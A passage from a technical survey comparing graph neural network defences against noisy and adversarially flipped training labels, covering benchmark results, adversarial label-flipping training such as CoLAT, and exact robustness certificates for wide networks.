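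Of the five methods, only NRGNN has a clear advantage. It starts slightly below GCN, but under uniform flips it gains a lead that grows to ten points at 50%. Under pair flips its lead reaches five points at 40% and then disappears. RTGNN also loses less accuracy than GCN, but it starts eight points lower and is clearly ahead only at 50% uniform flips. Once some labels are flipped, CP and PIGNN stay within about 2.5 points of GCN, and these differences are mostly within the variation between runs. CLNode is worse than GCN at every rate of uniform flips, perhaps because 140 labels are too few to hold any back.

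A better-trained GCN changes this result. In Kumar and Hemachandra's 2026 experiments on Cora, NRGNN trailed GCN at every rate of uniform flips, by 2.2 points at 10% and 6.8 at 50%. NRGNN still led under pair flips, by 4.5 points at 30% and 6.0 at 40%. Its advantage therefore seems more dependable under pair flips than under uniform flips.

### Results on other graphs

The next table shows each method's lead over GCN in the 2024 benchmark at 40% corruption, in whole points. The first number is for uniform flips and the second for pair flips.

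| Graph | Links per node | Homophily | NRGNN | RTGNN | CP | CLNode | PIGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.9 | 0.81 | +6, +5 | −2, +1 | +1, +2 | −4, +1 | −2, +2 |
| Citeseer | 2.7 | 0.74 | +11, +2 | +2, −6 | +3, 0 | 0, −1 | +6, +4 |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 0.80 | −1, −3 | +4, −3 | +2, 0 | −1, 0 | +5, +4 |
| DBLP | 6.0 | 0.83 | +6, +9 | +1, −2 | +1, +3 | −5, 0 | +3, +7 |
| Amazon-Computers | 35.8 | 0.78 | −8, −4 | −13, −11 | 0, 0 | +3, −1 | +2, −1 |
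| Amazon-Photo | 31.1 | 0.83 | −10, −8 | −2, −3 | −1, −2 | +2, −1 | 0, −1 |
| BlogCatalog | 66.1 | 0.40 | +8, +7 | +8, +5 | −2, 0 | −2, +1 | −15, −6 |
| Flickr | 63.3 | 0.24 | −7, −8 | −7, −4 | −7, −4 | −2, −1 | 0, +1 |

No method leads on every graph. NRGNN helps on three of the four sparse graphs but does badly on the two Amazon graphs. It is already nine to ten points behind GCN there when the labels are correct, so wrong labels do not cause the gap. On Amazon-Photo, both networks lose about 13 points when 40% of labels are flipped uniformly. A node with 31 neighbours has little to gain from more edges, and the extra edges may link it to nodes of other classes.

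The choice of baseline matters here too. At 20% uniform flips on Amazon-Photo, Ju and colleagues measured 83.7% for NRGNN and 82.2% for GCN, while Wang and colleagues measured 81.2% for NRGNN and 88.0% for GCN. The results differ mainly for GCN. Ju and colleagues trained on 1% of the nodes, or about 77 labels.

CLNode shows the opposite pattern, trailing GCN on most sparse graphs under uniform flips but leading on the Amazon graphs. Its lead on Amazon-Computers reaches eight points at 50% corruption. CLNode's difficulty score relies on the labels around each node, so the estimate is steadier when a node has many neighbours.

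At 50% pair flips, every method lost nearly half its clean accuracy on DBLP. GCN fell from 77.0% to 40.0%, CP from 78.2% to 40.4%, CLNode from 78.9% to 43.7% and RTGNN from 68.1% to 36.5%. NRGNN (81.4% to 47.5%) and PIGNN (78.4% to 46.7%) did slightly better, but the standard deviations at this rate were between 5 and 12 points.

On Flickr, a social network, none of the five methods beat GCN by as much as one percentage point at any rate of either kind of label flip. With correct labels, NRGNN scored 46.0% on Flickr and GCN scored 56.8%.

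The benchmark also includes seven defences designed for ordinary data such as images, and most made no significant difference to GCN. Three of them try to estimate the transition matrix $T$ and undo its effect. With so few labels, they usually learned a matrix that implied almost no label errors, so they corrected little.

### Accuracy beside wrong labels, and running time

Added edges should help most at nodes next to a wrong label. Wang and colleagues measured this with 30% uniform label flips. The table's accuracy figures are percentages for unlabelled nodes on Cora. The last column compares the time each method took to reach its best validation accuracy.

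| Network | Beside a correct label | No labelled neighbour | Beside a wrong label | Wrong training labels reproduced | Time (GCN = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.8 | 72.0 | 51.6 | 62% | 1 |
| NRGNN | 83.1 | 81.3 | 78.8 | 10% | 36 |
| RTGNN | 75.5 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 11% | 46 |
| CP | 80.9 | 72.3 | 51.5 | 65% | 63 |
| CLNode | 76.8 | 67.1 | 43.9 | 56% | 21 |
| PIGNN | 80.3 | 70.3 | 49.3 | 68% | 12 |

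The gap between nodes beside correct labels and nodes beside wrong ones is 29 points for GCN, but only four for NRGNN and six for RTGNN, the two methods in the table that add edges. These two methods also memorise far fewer wrong labels than GCN, probably for the same reason that GCN memorises fewer on dense graphs. The trade-off for NRGNN is that it reproduces only 85% of correct labels, compared with 99% for GCN.

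The group figures probably overstate the gain. NRGNN scores at least 78.8% in all three groups, but its overall test accuracy under the same flips is 74.9%. An average can't be lower than every group it includes, so the two measurements must cover different runs or different nodes.

The methods are also slow, and much slower on larger graphs. On DBLP, with 17,716 nodes, NRGNN took about 310 times as long as GCN, RTGNN 610 times, CP 730 times, PIGNN 70 times and CLNode 40 times. RNCGLN, which also learns new edges, took 2,946 times as long on DBLP and ran out of memory on Pubmed. GCN is so fast that NRGNN remains practical on graphs of this size, but NRGNN ran out of memory on OGBN-ArXiv in the tests by Ju and colleagues.

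### Influence contradiction

ICGNN, which Ju and colleagues published in January 2026, tries to find the wrong labels and repair them. It gives each labelled node $i$ an influence contradiction score,

$$\text{ICS}_i=\sum_{c\neq\tilde y_i}\frac{1}{|V_c|}\sum_{k\in V_c}T_{ki},$$

where $V_c$ is the set of labelled nodes recorded as class $c$. Here $T$ is not a transition matrix but the personalised PageRank matrix, and $T_{ki}$ is the influence between nodes $k$ and $i$. A node gets a high score if labelled nodes from other classes influence it strongly. ICGNN computes a second score from a graph that links each labelled node to the five with the most similar learned vectors, and averages the two.

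It then fits a mixture of two bell curves to the scores, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. This gives a probability $\beta_i$ that label $i$ is correct. The label used in training becomes

$$\beta_i\,\tilde y_i+(1-\beta_i)\,h_i,\qquad h_i=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k T_{ki}\,p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the current prediction at a nearby node $k$. Unlabelled nodes get $h_i$ as a pseudo-label. The loss is the cross-entropy over all nodes, plus a term for reconstructing edges like the one in NRGNN.

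These repairs are very conservative. The softmax acts on probabilities, which never exceed 1, so its output is nearly flat. With seven classes, even if all nearby nodes predict class A with certainty, $h_i$ gives A only 31% and every other class 11%. A then overtakes a wrong recorded label only if $\beta_i$ falls below about 16%. In most other cases, ICGNN softens the wrong label without replacing it.

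Ju and colleagues also prove that the scores of correct and wrong labels can't overlap if nodes of the true class have an average influence above one half on each node. Real training sets can't meet this condition because the influences on a node sum to one, so with 20 labelled nodes in a class, the average is at most 0.05. The support for the score therefore comes from experiments. On Amazon-Photo, it separated correct from wrong labels much more clearly than the training loss did.

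With 20% of labels flipped, ICGNN led GCN by 3.0 to 10.6 points under uniform flips and by 2.6 to 10.4 under pair flips, across six homophilous graphs. The largest lead was on Cora under uniform flips (80.9% to 70.3%). An unusually weak GCN result may have inflated that lead, because GCN did worse there under uniform flips than under pair flips, the reverse of the usual order. ICGNN led the best competing defence on each graph by only 0.2 to 2.0 points. At 40% flips, the highest rate tested, ICGNN stayed ahead of four other defences on DBLP and Pubmed, but that comparison does not include GCN.

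On Cora, skipping the label repair lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.7% under uniform flips. Leaving out either of the two scores lowered it by about 1.6 points.

### Entropy with and without a node

LENS, which Kumar and Hemachandra introduced in October 2026, looks for nodes that make the labels around their neighbours more mixed. It first trains a GCN and uses the GCN's predictions as labels for the unlabelled nodes. For each labelled node $v$ and each neighbour $u$, it computes the entropy of the labels around $u$ with and without $v$. If $u$ has three neighbours labelled A and one labelled B, the entropy is 0.56. It falls to zero without the B node and rises to 0.64 without one of the A nodes, so the B label is suspicious.

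One version of LENS adds up these changes over all neighbours and flags $v$ if removing it lowers the entropy overall. The other flags $v$ if removing it lowers the entropy at more than half its neighbours. LENS trains a final GCN on the labels it did not flag, and relabels flagged nodes so that their features still contribute.

Kumar and Hemachandra tested the screening on Cora with all 2,708 nodes labelled and 40% of the labels flipped uniformly. The summing version caught 91% of the wrong labels but also flagged 36% of the correct ones. The voting version caught 83% and flagged 13%. Most false alarms were near class boundaries, where correct labels are naturally mixed, so LENS runs a further check before rejecting a label.

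The kind of flip matters more than the version. With the summing version, about 8% of the labels that passed were wrong after 40% uniform flips, compared with 32.5% after 40% pair flips. The test was also favourable, because in practice most of the surrounding labels are predictions of a GCN trained on the wrong labels.

The accuracy tests on Cora go up to 50% uniform label flips and 40% pair flips. Kumar and Hemachandra report higher accuracy than the competing methods and running times about a tenth of those of other defences.

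### Adapting a pre-trained graph model

A graph foundation model learns from many graphs first and then adapts to a new task with a small labelled set. Zhao, Shi and Dong (2026), in *Towards Robust Adaptation of Graph Foundation Models under Label Noise*, a paper from November 2026, address the danger that wrong labels destroy what the model has already learned. Their method, PACT, relies on the number of weights that training can change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, a cheaper technique, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns only a small correction,

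$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}EF,$$

where $E$ and $F$ are narrow matrices of rank $r$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a matrix of 512 by 512, a correction of rank 8 has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 262,144, which leaves less room to memorise individual errors. On a model called RiemannGFM, full fine-tuning was more accurate than LoRA with correct labels but lost more accuracy at 50% uniform flips.

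PACT trains a LoRA "teacher" on the recorded labels, then trains a fully tuned "student" on the teacher's predictions and the labels it selects as reliable. To select these labels, PACT represents each node by its raw features, its vector in the frozen model and its vector in the teacher. It groups the nodes into more clusters than there are classes, uses the teacher's predictions to match each cluster to a class, and compares each node's label with its cluster's class. Label flips can't distort the raw features or the frozen model's vectors, because neither depends on the labels.

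Zhao and colleagues report that PACT outperforms the methods they compared it with. A fair test of its resistance to wrong labels would compare it with the same foundation model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same flipped labels. A lead over a GCN trained from scratch could also come from the knowledge of other graphs that PACT starts with.

### When the surrounding labels mislead

Nearly all these defences treat a label as suspect if it differs from the labels of nearby nodes. "Nearby" can mean linked, similar in features or in the same cluster. This approach requires that nearby nodes mostly share a class and that most of their labels are right.

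The first condition is weak on Flickr, where only 24% of edges join nodes of the same class. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures there to heterophily. But NRGNN and RTGNN did well on BlogCatalog, which is also heterophilous, with 40% of edges joining nodes of the same class, so a low homophily ratio does not rule out a gain. Accuracy before any labels are flipped may also matter. GCN classifies 77% of nodes correctly on clean BlogCatalog and 57% on clean Flickr, so pseudo-labels on Flickr are probably wrong much more often. PIGNN, which treats edges as evidence of a shared class, fails badly on BlogCatalog. Ju and colleagues tested ICGNN on Cornell, a small heterophilous graph of web pages, where it scored 44.7% and NRGNN scored 40.4%. They did not include a classifier that ignores edges in that comparison, though such a classifier often does better on heterophilous graphs.

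The second condition fails completely at 50% pair flips. Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and a method has sorted the nodes perfectly into one cluster per class. The first cluster then has equal numbers of labels A and B, the second B and C, and the third C and A. The clusters could be A, B and C, with half of each mislabelled as the next class, or equally well B, C and A, with half of each mislabelled as the previous one. Without some labels known to be correct, no method can tell which explanation is true. This explains why all six networks score between 41.8% and 44.2% on Cora at that rate. Above 50%, correct labels are in the minority, and a method that trusts the majority would replace them with wrong ones.

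Wrong majorities can also form at much lower overall error rates if the errors cluster. Kumar and Hemachandra prove that uniform and pair flips never lower the entropy of the expected label mix around a node, but errors that depend on the class or the node can. If half of a node's neighbours belong to class A and half to class B, and an annotator labels them all A, the entropy falls to zero and nothing looks suspicious. Language-model annotators produce clusters of this kind. An attacker can create them by using the whole budget on two classes, and neither CP nor RTGNN withstood such flips.

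## Training on deliberately flipped labels

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in its training. Researchers first used it against altered inputs. They repeatedly made small changes to the training images to raise the loss, and the model learned to classify the changed images correctly. Two recent defences flip training labels for the same purpose, even though a model learns wrong answers from wrong labels. They flip a few labels at a time and keep changing which ones, so that the model can't depend heavily on any one label.

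### Deliberate flips without a graph

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, introduced the first such defence, FLORAL. It trains a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that assigns a point $x$ to one of two classes, +1 or −1, by

$$f(x)=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_j\lambda_j\,\tilde y_j\,k(x,x_j)+b\Big).$$

Here $k$ measures the similarity of two points, $\tilde y_j$ is the recorded label of training point $j$, $b$ is a constant, and $\lambda_j$ is a learned non-negative weight. Points with large weights largely determine the boundary between the classes, so flipping their labels does the most damage.

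In each round, FLORAL ranks the training points by $\lambda_j$, randomly picks $k$ of the top $B$, flips their labels, and updates the weights by one step. In the experiments, $B$ was twice $k$. The next round uses the updated weights to choose a new set of labels to flip.

With 25% of the labels attacked on Moon, an artificial dataset of points in two classes, FLORAL's final accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary SVM and 64.7% for a neural network. With 40% of labels flipped on IMDB film reviews, FLORAL scored 86.4% and RoBERTa, a language model, scored 77.2%. But an ordinary SVM trained on RoBERTa's vectors scored 85.8%, so FLORAL's training on deliberately flipped labels accounts for less than one point of its gain over RoBERTa.

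Bal and colleagues also found that FLORAL returned 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels to their true class. Flipping a wrong label always restores the right one when there are only two classes, but with more classes it can produce another wrong label.

### How CoLAT chooses its flips

Two of the researchers behind FLORAL, Bal and Muehlebach, then worked with Bissessur on CoLAT, which applies the idea to graphs. CoLAT trains two networks, a classifier and a detection network, and repeats four steps:

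1. The detection network learns a vector for each node, such that linked nodes with the same label have similar vectors.
2. CoLAT uses these vectors to score how badly each label fits its neighbourhood.
3. It selects the worst-fitting labels, up to a fixed share, and changes each to the class with the highest classification loss.
4. The classifier takes a training step on the resulting labels.

The first step uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of some pairs together and pushes others apart. CoLAT's loss runs over the edges and has a margin $\gamma$. A standard loss of this kind gives each linked pair the penalty

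$$\ell_{ij}=\begin{cases}1-s_{ij}&\text{if }\tilde y_i=\tilde y_j\\ \max(0,\;s_{ij}-\gamma)&\text{if }\tilde y_i\neq\tilde y_j,\end{cases}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The total loss is the sum over all edges, and a matching score for node $i$ is its average penalty,

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\ell_{ij}.$$

Suppose a node of class A has four neighbours labelled A, with a similarity of 0.9 to each, and $\gamma=0.5$. Its score is 0.1 if it is labelled A and 0.4 if it is mislabelled B. To lower the score of 0.4, training pushes the node's vector away from those of its neighbours, but this is difficult because message passing gives linked nodes similar vectors.

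The loss in the third step is the classifier's. Under cross-entropy, it is highest for the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. CoLAT therefore creates a difficult set of labels, and any repair of suspicious labels is a side effect, whereas ICGNN and RTGNN are designed to repair them.

CoLAT is fast because its contrastive loss compares only linked nodes. On Coauthor-Physics, a network of 34,493 researchers, CoLAT trained in 7.7 seconds, compared with 4.2 for GCN and 859 for RTGNN.

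### Accuracy under chosen flips

Bissessur and colleagues compared CoLAT with GCN and four other defences (PIGNN, RTGNN, CP and CRGNN). CRGNN also uses a contrastive loss, but compares altered copies of the graph. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over five runs under the two-class kernel attack (NTK) and the unrestricted linear attack (SMulti). "Best other" is the highest score among the four defences other than CoLAT.

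| Graph and network | NTK 5% | NTK 10% | NTK 20% | NTK 30% | SMulti 5% | SMulti 10% | SMulti 20% | SMulti 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 76.8 | 64.7 | 53.8 | 46.3 | 75.9 | 66.7 | 49.3 | 35.6 |
| Cora-ML, CoLAT | 83.1 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 74.7 | 67.4 |
| Cora-ML, best other | 79.9 | 67.3 | 54.3 | 46.6 | 78.9 | 74.5 | 69.1 | 48.9 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 74.0 | 67.2 | 36.8 | 33.2 | 68.4 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 41.0 |
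| Citeseer, CoLAT | 75.7 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 42.9 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 59.4 |
| Citeseer, best other | 72.7 | 68.9 | 38.2 | 35.7 | 73.3 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 47.3 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 73.5 | 69.4 | 48.2 | 35.2 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 49.9 |
| Pubmed, CoLAT | 77.0 | 77.1 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 74.9 | 71.1 |
| Pubmed, best other | 76.9 | 74.2 | 55.6 | 45.7 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 69.0 | 54.7 |

CoLAT has the highest accuracy in 21 of the 24 cases, and PIGNN in the other three. CoLAT's lead over GCN averages 1.2 points with correct labels, but grows to 4 points at a 5% budget, 8 at 10%, 18 at 20% and 22 at 30%. This growth is good evidence that CoLAT resists these attacks, because a better classifier with no added resistance would keep a roughly constant lead.

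PIGNN is usually the best of the four other defences. Its largest gain over GCN is almost 20 points, on Cora-ML under SMulti at 20%. Under NTK at 20% and 30% on the same graph, however, none of the four beats GCN by as much as one point.

The resistance can end abruptly. On Pubmed, CoLAT scores between 74% and 77% at every NTK budget up to 30%, but 43.6% at 40% and 38.7% at 50%. GCN scores 40.4% and 31.9% at these two budgets. NTK swaps labels between the two most common classes, which contain about 79% of Pubmed's nodes, so about 38% of the labels in these classes are wrong at a budget of 30% and about 51% at a budget of 40%. CoLAT probably fails at 40% because correct labels are no longer the majority in these classes.

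Under SMulti, which can spread its flips over all classes, CoLAT declines more slowly. At a 50% budget it still scores 61.1% on Cora-ML, compared with 27.6% for GCN.

### Other networks and other graphs

CoLAT also works when both of its networks are GATs or GraphSAGEs. The next table shows accuracy in percent on Cora-ML under LafAK, the older two-class attack.

| Network | Clean labels | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
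|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 80.1 | 73.7 | 61.5 | 52.0 |
| GCN with CoLAT | 83.8 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 70.1 | 62.2 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 79.1 | 75.8 | 62.9 | 53.0 |
| GAT with CoLAT | 84.4 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.8 | 80.4 | 74.6 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| GraphSAGE with CoLAT | 81.0 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Without CoLAT, GraphSAGE scores within two points of GCN at budgets up to 20% and six points higher at 30%, so separate weights give little protection against this attack at most budgets. With CoLAT, GAT and GraphSAGE lose six to eight points at 30%, while GCN loses almost 22. CoLAT may therefore work less well with GCN than with the other two networks, though this comparison covers one graph and one attack.

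On OGBN-ArXiv, CoLAT helps less. Under SMulti at 30% corruption, CoLAT scores 24.9% and GCN 20.7%, so neither is usable. Under NTK at 30%, CoLAT scores 61.8% and GCN 47.4%. At 5% and 10%, the two score within about 1.5 points of each other under both attacks.

The attacks on this graph were also weak at small budgets. The attack software could not process the whole graph, so Bissessur and colleagues divided it into parts and attacked each separately. At a 5% budget, NTK then lowered GCN's accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas the two-class linear attack of Lingam and colleagues reduced it to 48.2%.

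Heterophilous graphs are harder for CoLAT because it scores disagreement with neighbours as suspicious. On Actor, which links actors who appear together, CoLAT scored 27.8% with correct labels and GCN 29.4%. CoLAT stayed slightly behind under NTK. Under SMulti it led by 24.4% to 20.0% at a 10% budget and by 14.4% to 10.8% at 30%. Random guessing among Actor's five classes scores 20%, so the lead at the 30% budget has no practical value.

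CoLAT does worse on Amazon-ratings, another heterophilous graph. With correct labels, it scores five points below GCN. Under SMulti, it beats GCN by two points at a 20% budget and trails at every other budget from 5% to 50%.

### Why adding wrong labels can help

A small calculation shows how flips can limit memorisation. Suppose a two-class network gives the recorded label of a node the probability $q$. Under cross-entropy, training pushes the network's score for that label upwards with strength $1-q$, which is positive until the network is completely certain. If the experimenter flips the label with probability $p$ at each step, the average push is

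$$(1-p)(1-q)-p\,q=1-p-q.$$

With $p=0.1$, the push reaches zero at $q=0.9$ and reverses beyond that. Past this point, more confidence in a single label no longer reduces the network's expected loss, whether the label is right or wrong.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for an idealised two-layer network in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*. Each training example contains a weak signal shared by its whole class and strong noise unique to that example. Ordinary training brings the training loss close to zero by memorising the noise, and the network then misclassifies at least 24% of new examples. When a small random share of the labels is flipped at each step, the training loss stays high, but the test error becomes very small if the data have enough dimensions.

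The difference arises because each example's noise occurs only in that example, so flipping its label undoes part of what the network has memorised about it. The signal occurs in all examples, and most of them keep their labels at any given step. In a graph, the network must also memorise a wrong label that contradicts its neighbourhood from the peculiarities of one node. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes correct recorded labels and random flips.

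CoLAT chooses which labels to flip, and the choice affects accuracy. When Bissessur and colleagues made it flip the labels that best fitted their neighbourhoods, accuracy on Cora-ML under NTK at 10% was 57.4%, seven points below undefended GCN and 20 below normal CoLAT. Flipping labels according to the classifier's own loss, without a detection network, barely raised accuracy under NTK at 30% and raised it by about five points under SMulti.

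A count of the labels on Cora-ML after SMulti at 10% shows what the normal version does:

| Change made by CoLAT | Labels |
|---|---|
| Wrong label restored to the true class | 10 |
| Wrong label changed to another wrong class | 7 |
| Wrong label left as it was | 11 |
| Correct label changed to a wrong one | 13 |

The attack made 28 labels wrong, and 31 were wrong after CoLAT's changes, yet accuracy rose from 66.7% to 78.8%. The gain may come from where the errors were, since their number didn't fall. The attacker chose its 28 flips to reinforce one another, and CoLAT left only 11 of them in place. The attacker didn't choose the 13 errors that CoLAT introduced, and these may partly cancel out, as uniform flips do. Lingam and colleagues measured about the same accuracy, 78.8%, for GCN with 10% random flips, although in a different set-up.

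CoLAT finds wrong labels much better than chance. Of the 30 labels it changed, 17 had been wrong, whereas a random selection would have contained about three wrong labels. It also restored ten of those 17 to their true class, which is harder to explain. A random choice among the six other classes would have restored about three, and there is no obvious reason for a rule that picks the least likely class to do better.

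But restoring labels isn't essential. In one run under NTK at 10%, CoLAT restored none of the poisoned labels and still gained ten points. A single round of repair was also much less effective than repeated flipping. When Bissessur and colleagues trained the detection network first, used it to change the suspicious labels once and then trained the classifier, the gain at a 20% budget was about one point under NTK and eight under SMulti, compared with 13 and 25 for full CoLAT.

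### Whether the comparison is fair

The validation labels on Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed were apparently corrupted too. Bissessur and colleagues used the data splits and protocol of Lingam and colleagues, which exposes both training and validation labels to the attacker. The 28 poisoned labels fit this, because they are 10% of Cora-ML's 280 training and validation labels combined. CoLAT also did well on Amazon-Photo and two co-author networks, but there they used equal class sizes and validation sets larger than the training sets. Both choices are among the six evaluation errors, so these results are weaker evidence.

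Using CoLAT also didn't require knowing how strong the attack was. The experimenters chose CoLAT's flip budget from 3%, 5% and 10% by validation accuracy, while the attacker flipped up to 50% of the labels.

The GCN baseline is more doubtful. The researchers tuned every method with 50 trials but then kept each method's settings fixed across all experiments. Under SMulti at 30% on Cora-ML, their GCN scored 12 points lower than the untuned GCN of Lingam and colleagues, which reached 47.8% under what appears to be the same attack. CoLAT's 32-point lead there may therefore come partly from a weak baseline, though it would still lead the higher-scoring GCN by about 20 points.

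Bissessur and colleagues mention early stopping only for CoLAT, while the other defences trained for a fixed 200 epochs. Early stopping could favour CoLAT by limiting memorisation. But the version with a single round of repair also stopped early and gained little under NTK, which suggests that early stopping is not the main reason for CoLAT's advantage.

Some baseline figures appear to contain copying errors. CRGNN's four SMulti results on Coauthor-Physics match its Citeseer results exactly, including the standard deviations. This affects the ranking of the other defences more than CoLAT's lead over GCN.

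The largest gap in the experiments is the choice of attacks. They leave out the two-class linear attack, which was the strongest on average in the tests by Lingam and colleagues, and include no attack designed against CoLAT. Bissessur and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who targets the detection network could reduce its accuracy, but argue that such an attack would be hard to compute because both networks change during training.

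*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* gives a reason for caution. It found that seven defences against false edges were weaker under attacks tailored to them, and that almost none of the 49 defences it reviewed had been tested against such attacks. The study left out adversarial training, so its results don't show how a method like CoLAT would fare.

A first test of CoLAT could use a simpler attack instead of solving the full problem. Many of the broken defences removed edges with some suspicious property, and the attacker chose edges without it. Against CoLAT, an attacker could train a detection network on the correct labels, score every possible flip, and run the linear attack using only flips with low scores. These flips would mostly be at nodes near a class boundary, where the new label matches many of the node's neighbours. The restriction would weaken the attack against GCN,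 but CoLAT would be less likely to find the flips.

It is uncertain how much an attack fitted to CoLAT would achieve, since the meta attacks, which were fitted to the actual GCN, did less damage on average than the linear ones. Until someone tries such an attack, the results show only that CoLAT outperforms GCN on homophilous citation networks when the attacker ignores the defence. Its accuracy could be considerably lower against an attacker who knows about it.

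## Defences with proofs

A robustness certificate is a proof that no set of label flips within a stated budget can change a prediction, so it also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Researchers have certified graph networks by computing the worst flips exactly, which works for very wide networks, and by training many models, each on a separate group of labels, and taking a vote among them.

The certified ratio is the share of test predictions that provably cannot change. It includes wrong predictions, so a network that always predicts the same class has a certified ratio of 100%. Certified accuracy counts only the certified predictions that are correct.

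### Computing the worst flips exactly

Surrogate attacks solve the attacker's problem only for a simpler model. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues) solves the problem exactly for networks with infinitely wide layers. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) had taken a similar approach to altered node features, but without an exact result.

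Suppose there are two classes, coded +1 and −1. The soft-margin loss penalises a labelled node unless its score is at least 1 on the correct side of zero. With this loss, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that measures similarity by the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$. The score of test node $t$ is

$$f(t)=\sum_{i\in V_L}\tilde y_i\,\alpha_i\,\Theta_{ti},$$

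where training sets each weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a constant $C$. The predicted class is the sign of the score. After training, every labelled node satisfies one of three conditions:

$$\tilde y_i f(i)\ \begin{cases}\ge 1&\text{if }\alpha_i=0\\ =1&\text{if }0<\alpha_i<C\\ \le 1&\text{if }\alpha_i=C.\end{cases}$$

The training problem is convex, so any weights that meet these conditions solve it. The conditions can therefore replace the training run in the attacker's problem.

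The remaining difficulty is that the problem multiplies unknown labels by unknown weights. Since a label is either +1 or −1, a new variable $z_i$ can stand for the product $\tilde y_i\alpha_i$ if it obeys four linear inequalities:

$$\alpha_i-z_i\le C(1-\tilde y_i),\qquad \alpha_i+z_i\le C(1+\tilde y_i),\qquad -\alpha_i\le z_i\le\alpha_i.$$

If $\tilde y_i=1$, these leave only $z_i=\alpha_i$, and if $\tilde y_i=-1$, only $z_i=-\alpha_i$. Similar steps turn the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints but requires some variables to be integers. A standard solver then either finds flips that change the prediction or proves that none exist.

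The program uses three yes-or-no variables per labelled node, one for its label and two for whether its weight is at a limit. With 20 labelled nodes, there are 60 variables, and the solver takes seconds to minutes per test node. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of labelled nodes.

### One test node or the whole test set

The program above certifies each test node separately, so the attacker can choose different flips for each node. A collective certificate allows only one set of flips for the whole test set. Suppose there are three test nodes, the budget is one flip, and each prediction depends on a different label. The attacker can change any one of the predictions, so the node-by-node certified ratio is zero. But one flip can change only one prediction, so the collective ratio is 67%.

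The collective version is closer to a real attack, because a network normally trains once on one set of labels. It is also slower, taking 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases on two-class Cora-ML with 50 test nodes.

Sabanayagam and colleagues ran most of their tests on two-class problems, using the two largest classes of Cora-ML, Citeseer and other graphs. They labelled ten nodes per class, so a budget of 5% is one flip and 10% is two. When nodes were considered individually, some predictions on Cora-ML were still guaranteed safe at 15%, but no network had any at 20%. On Citeseer, the guarantees disappeared between 10% and 15%. On a synthetic graph, they disappeared between 15% and 20% for most networks and between 25% and 30% for the linear GCN. However, GCN's collective ratio on Cora-ML was still 43.6% at 20%.

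More classes make node-by-node guarantees even weaker. On the full six-class Citeseer graph with 20 labels per class, GCN's certified accuracy fell from 66.0% with no flipped labels to 10.7% with one and zero with two. The linear GCN's certified accuracy fell from 65.3% to 35.3% with one flipped label and 9.3% with two.

### Which architectures rank highest

At a 5% budget on two-class Cora-ML, node-by-node certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for an MLP, which ignores the edges. The table gives collective certified ratios on the same graph, as percentages averaged over five runs.

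| Network | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| Linear GCN | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| MLP | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 | 17.2 |

Flipping one well-chosen label can change about 14% of GCN's predictions, and flipping two can change 44%. APPNP and the linear GCN do slightly better at these budgets. This supports the earlier suggestion that APPNP's wide neighbourhoods help against chosen flips, but only at small budgets, since APPNP does worse than GCN at budgets of 15% and above.

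The ranking of the networks changes from graph to graph. On Citeseer at 5%, the best network was a GCN with skip connections, which pass earlier vectors directly to later layers. Its certified ratio was 81.2%, compared with 65.6% for plain GCN. On the synthetic graph at 15%, the linear GCN reached 82.3% and plain GCN 48.0%. The linear GCN has a better average rank than plain GCN on every graph, so removing the ReLU seems to do no harm and may help.

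Most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Each certificate is exact for its own labelled nodes and test nodes, but results vary widely between runs. GCN's standard deviation at 10% on Cora-ML is 10.7 points. Only the MLP's 20-point deficit at 5% is clearly larger than this variation.

The ranking also reflects differences in regularisation. Sabanayagam and colleagues chose $C$ separately for each network by cross-validation, and a smaller $C$ limits how much weight any one label can have. On the synthetic graph, APPNP used $C=0.5$ and most other networks used 0.001. The proofs are for a fixed $C$, so they do not cover a defender who chooses it again using the flipped labels.

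### The plateau at middle budgets

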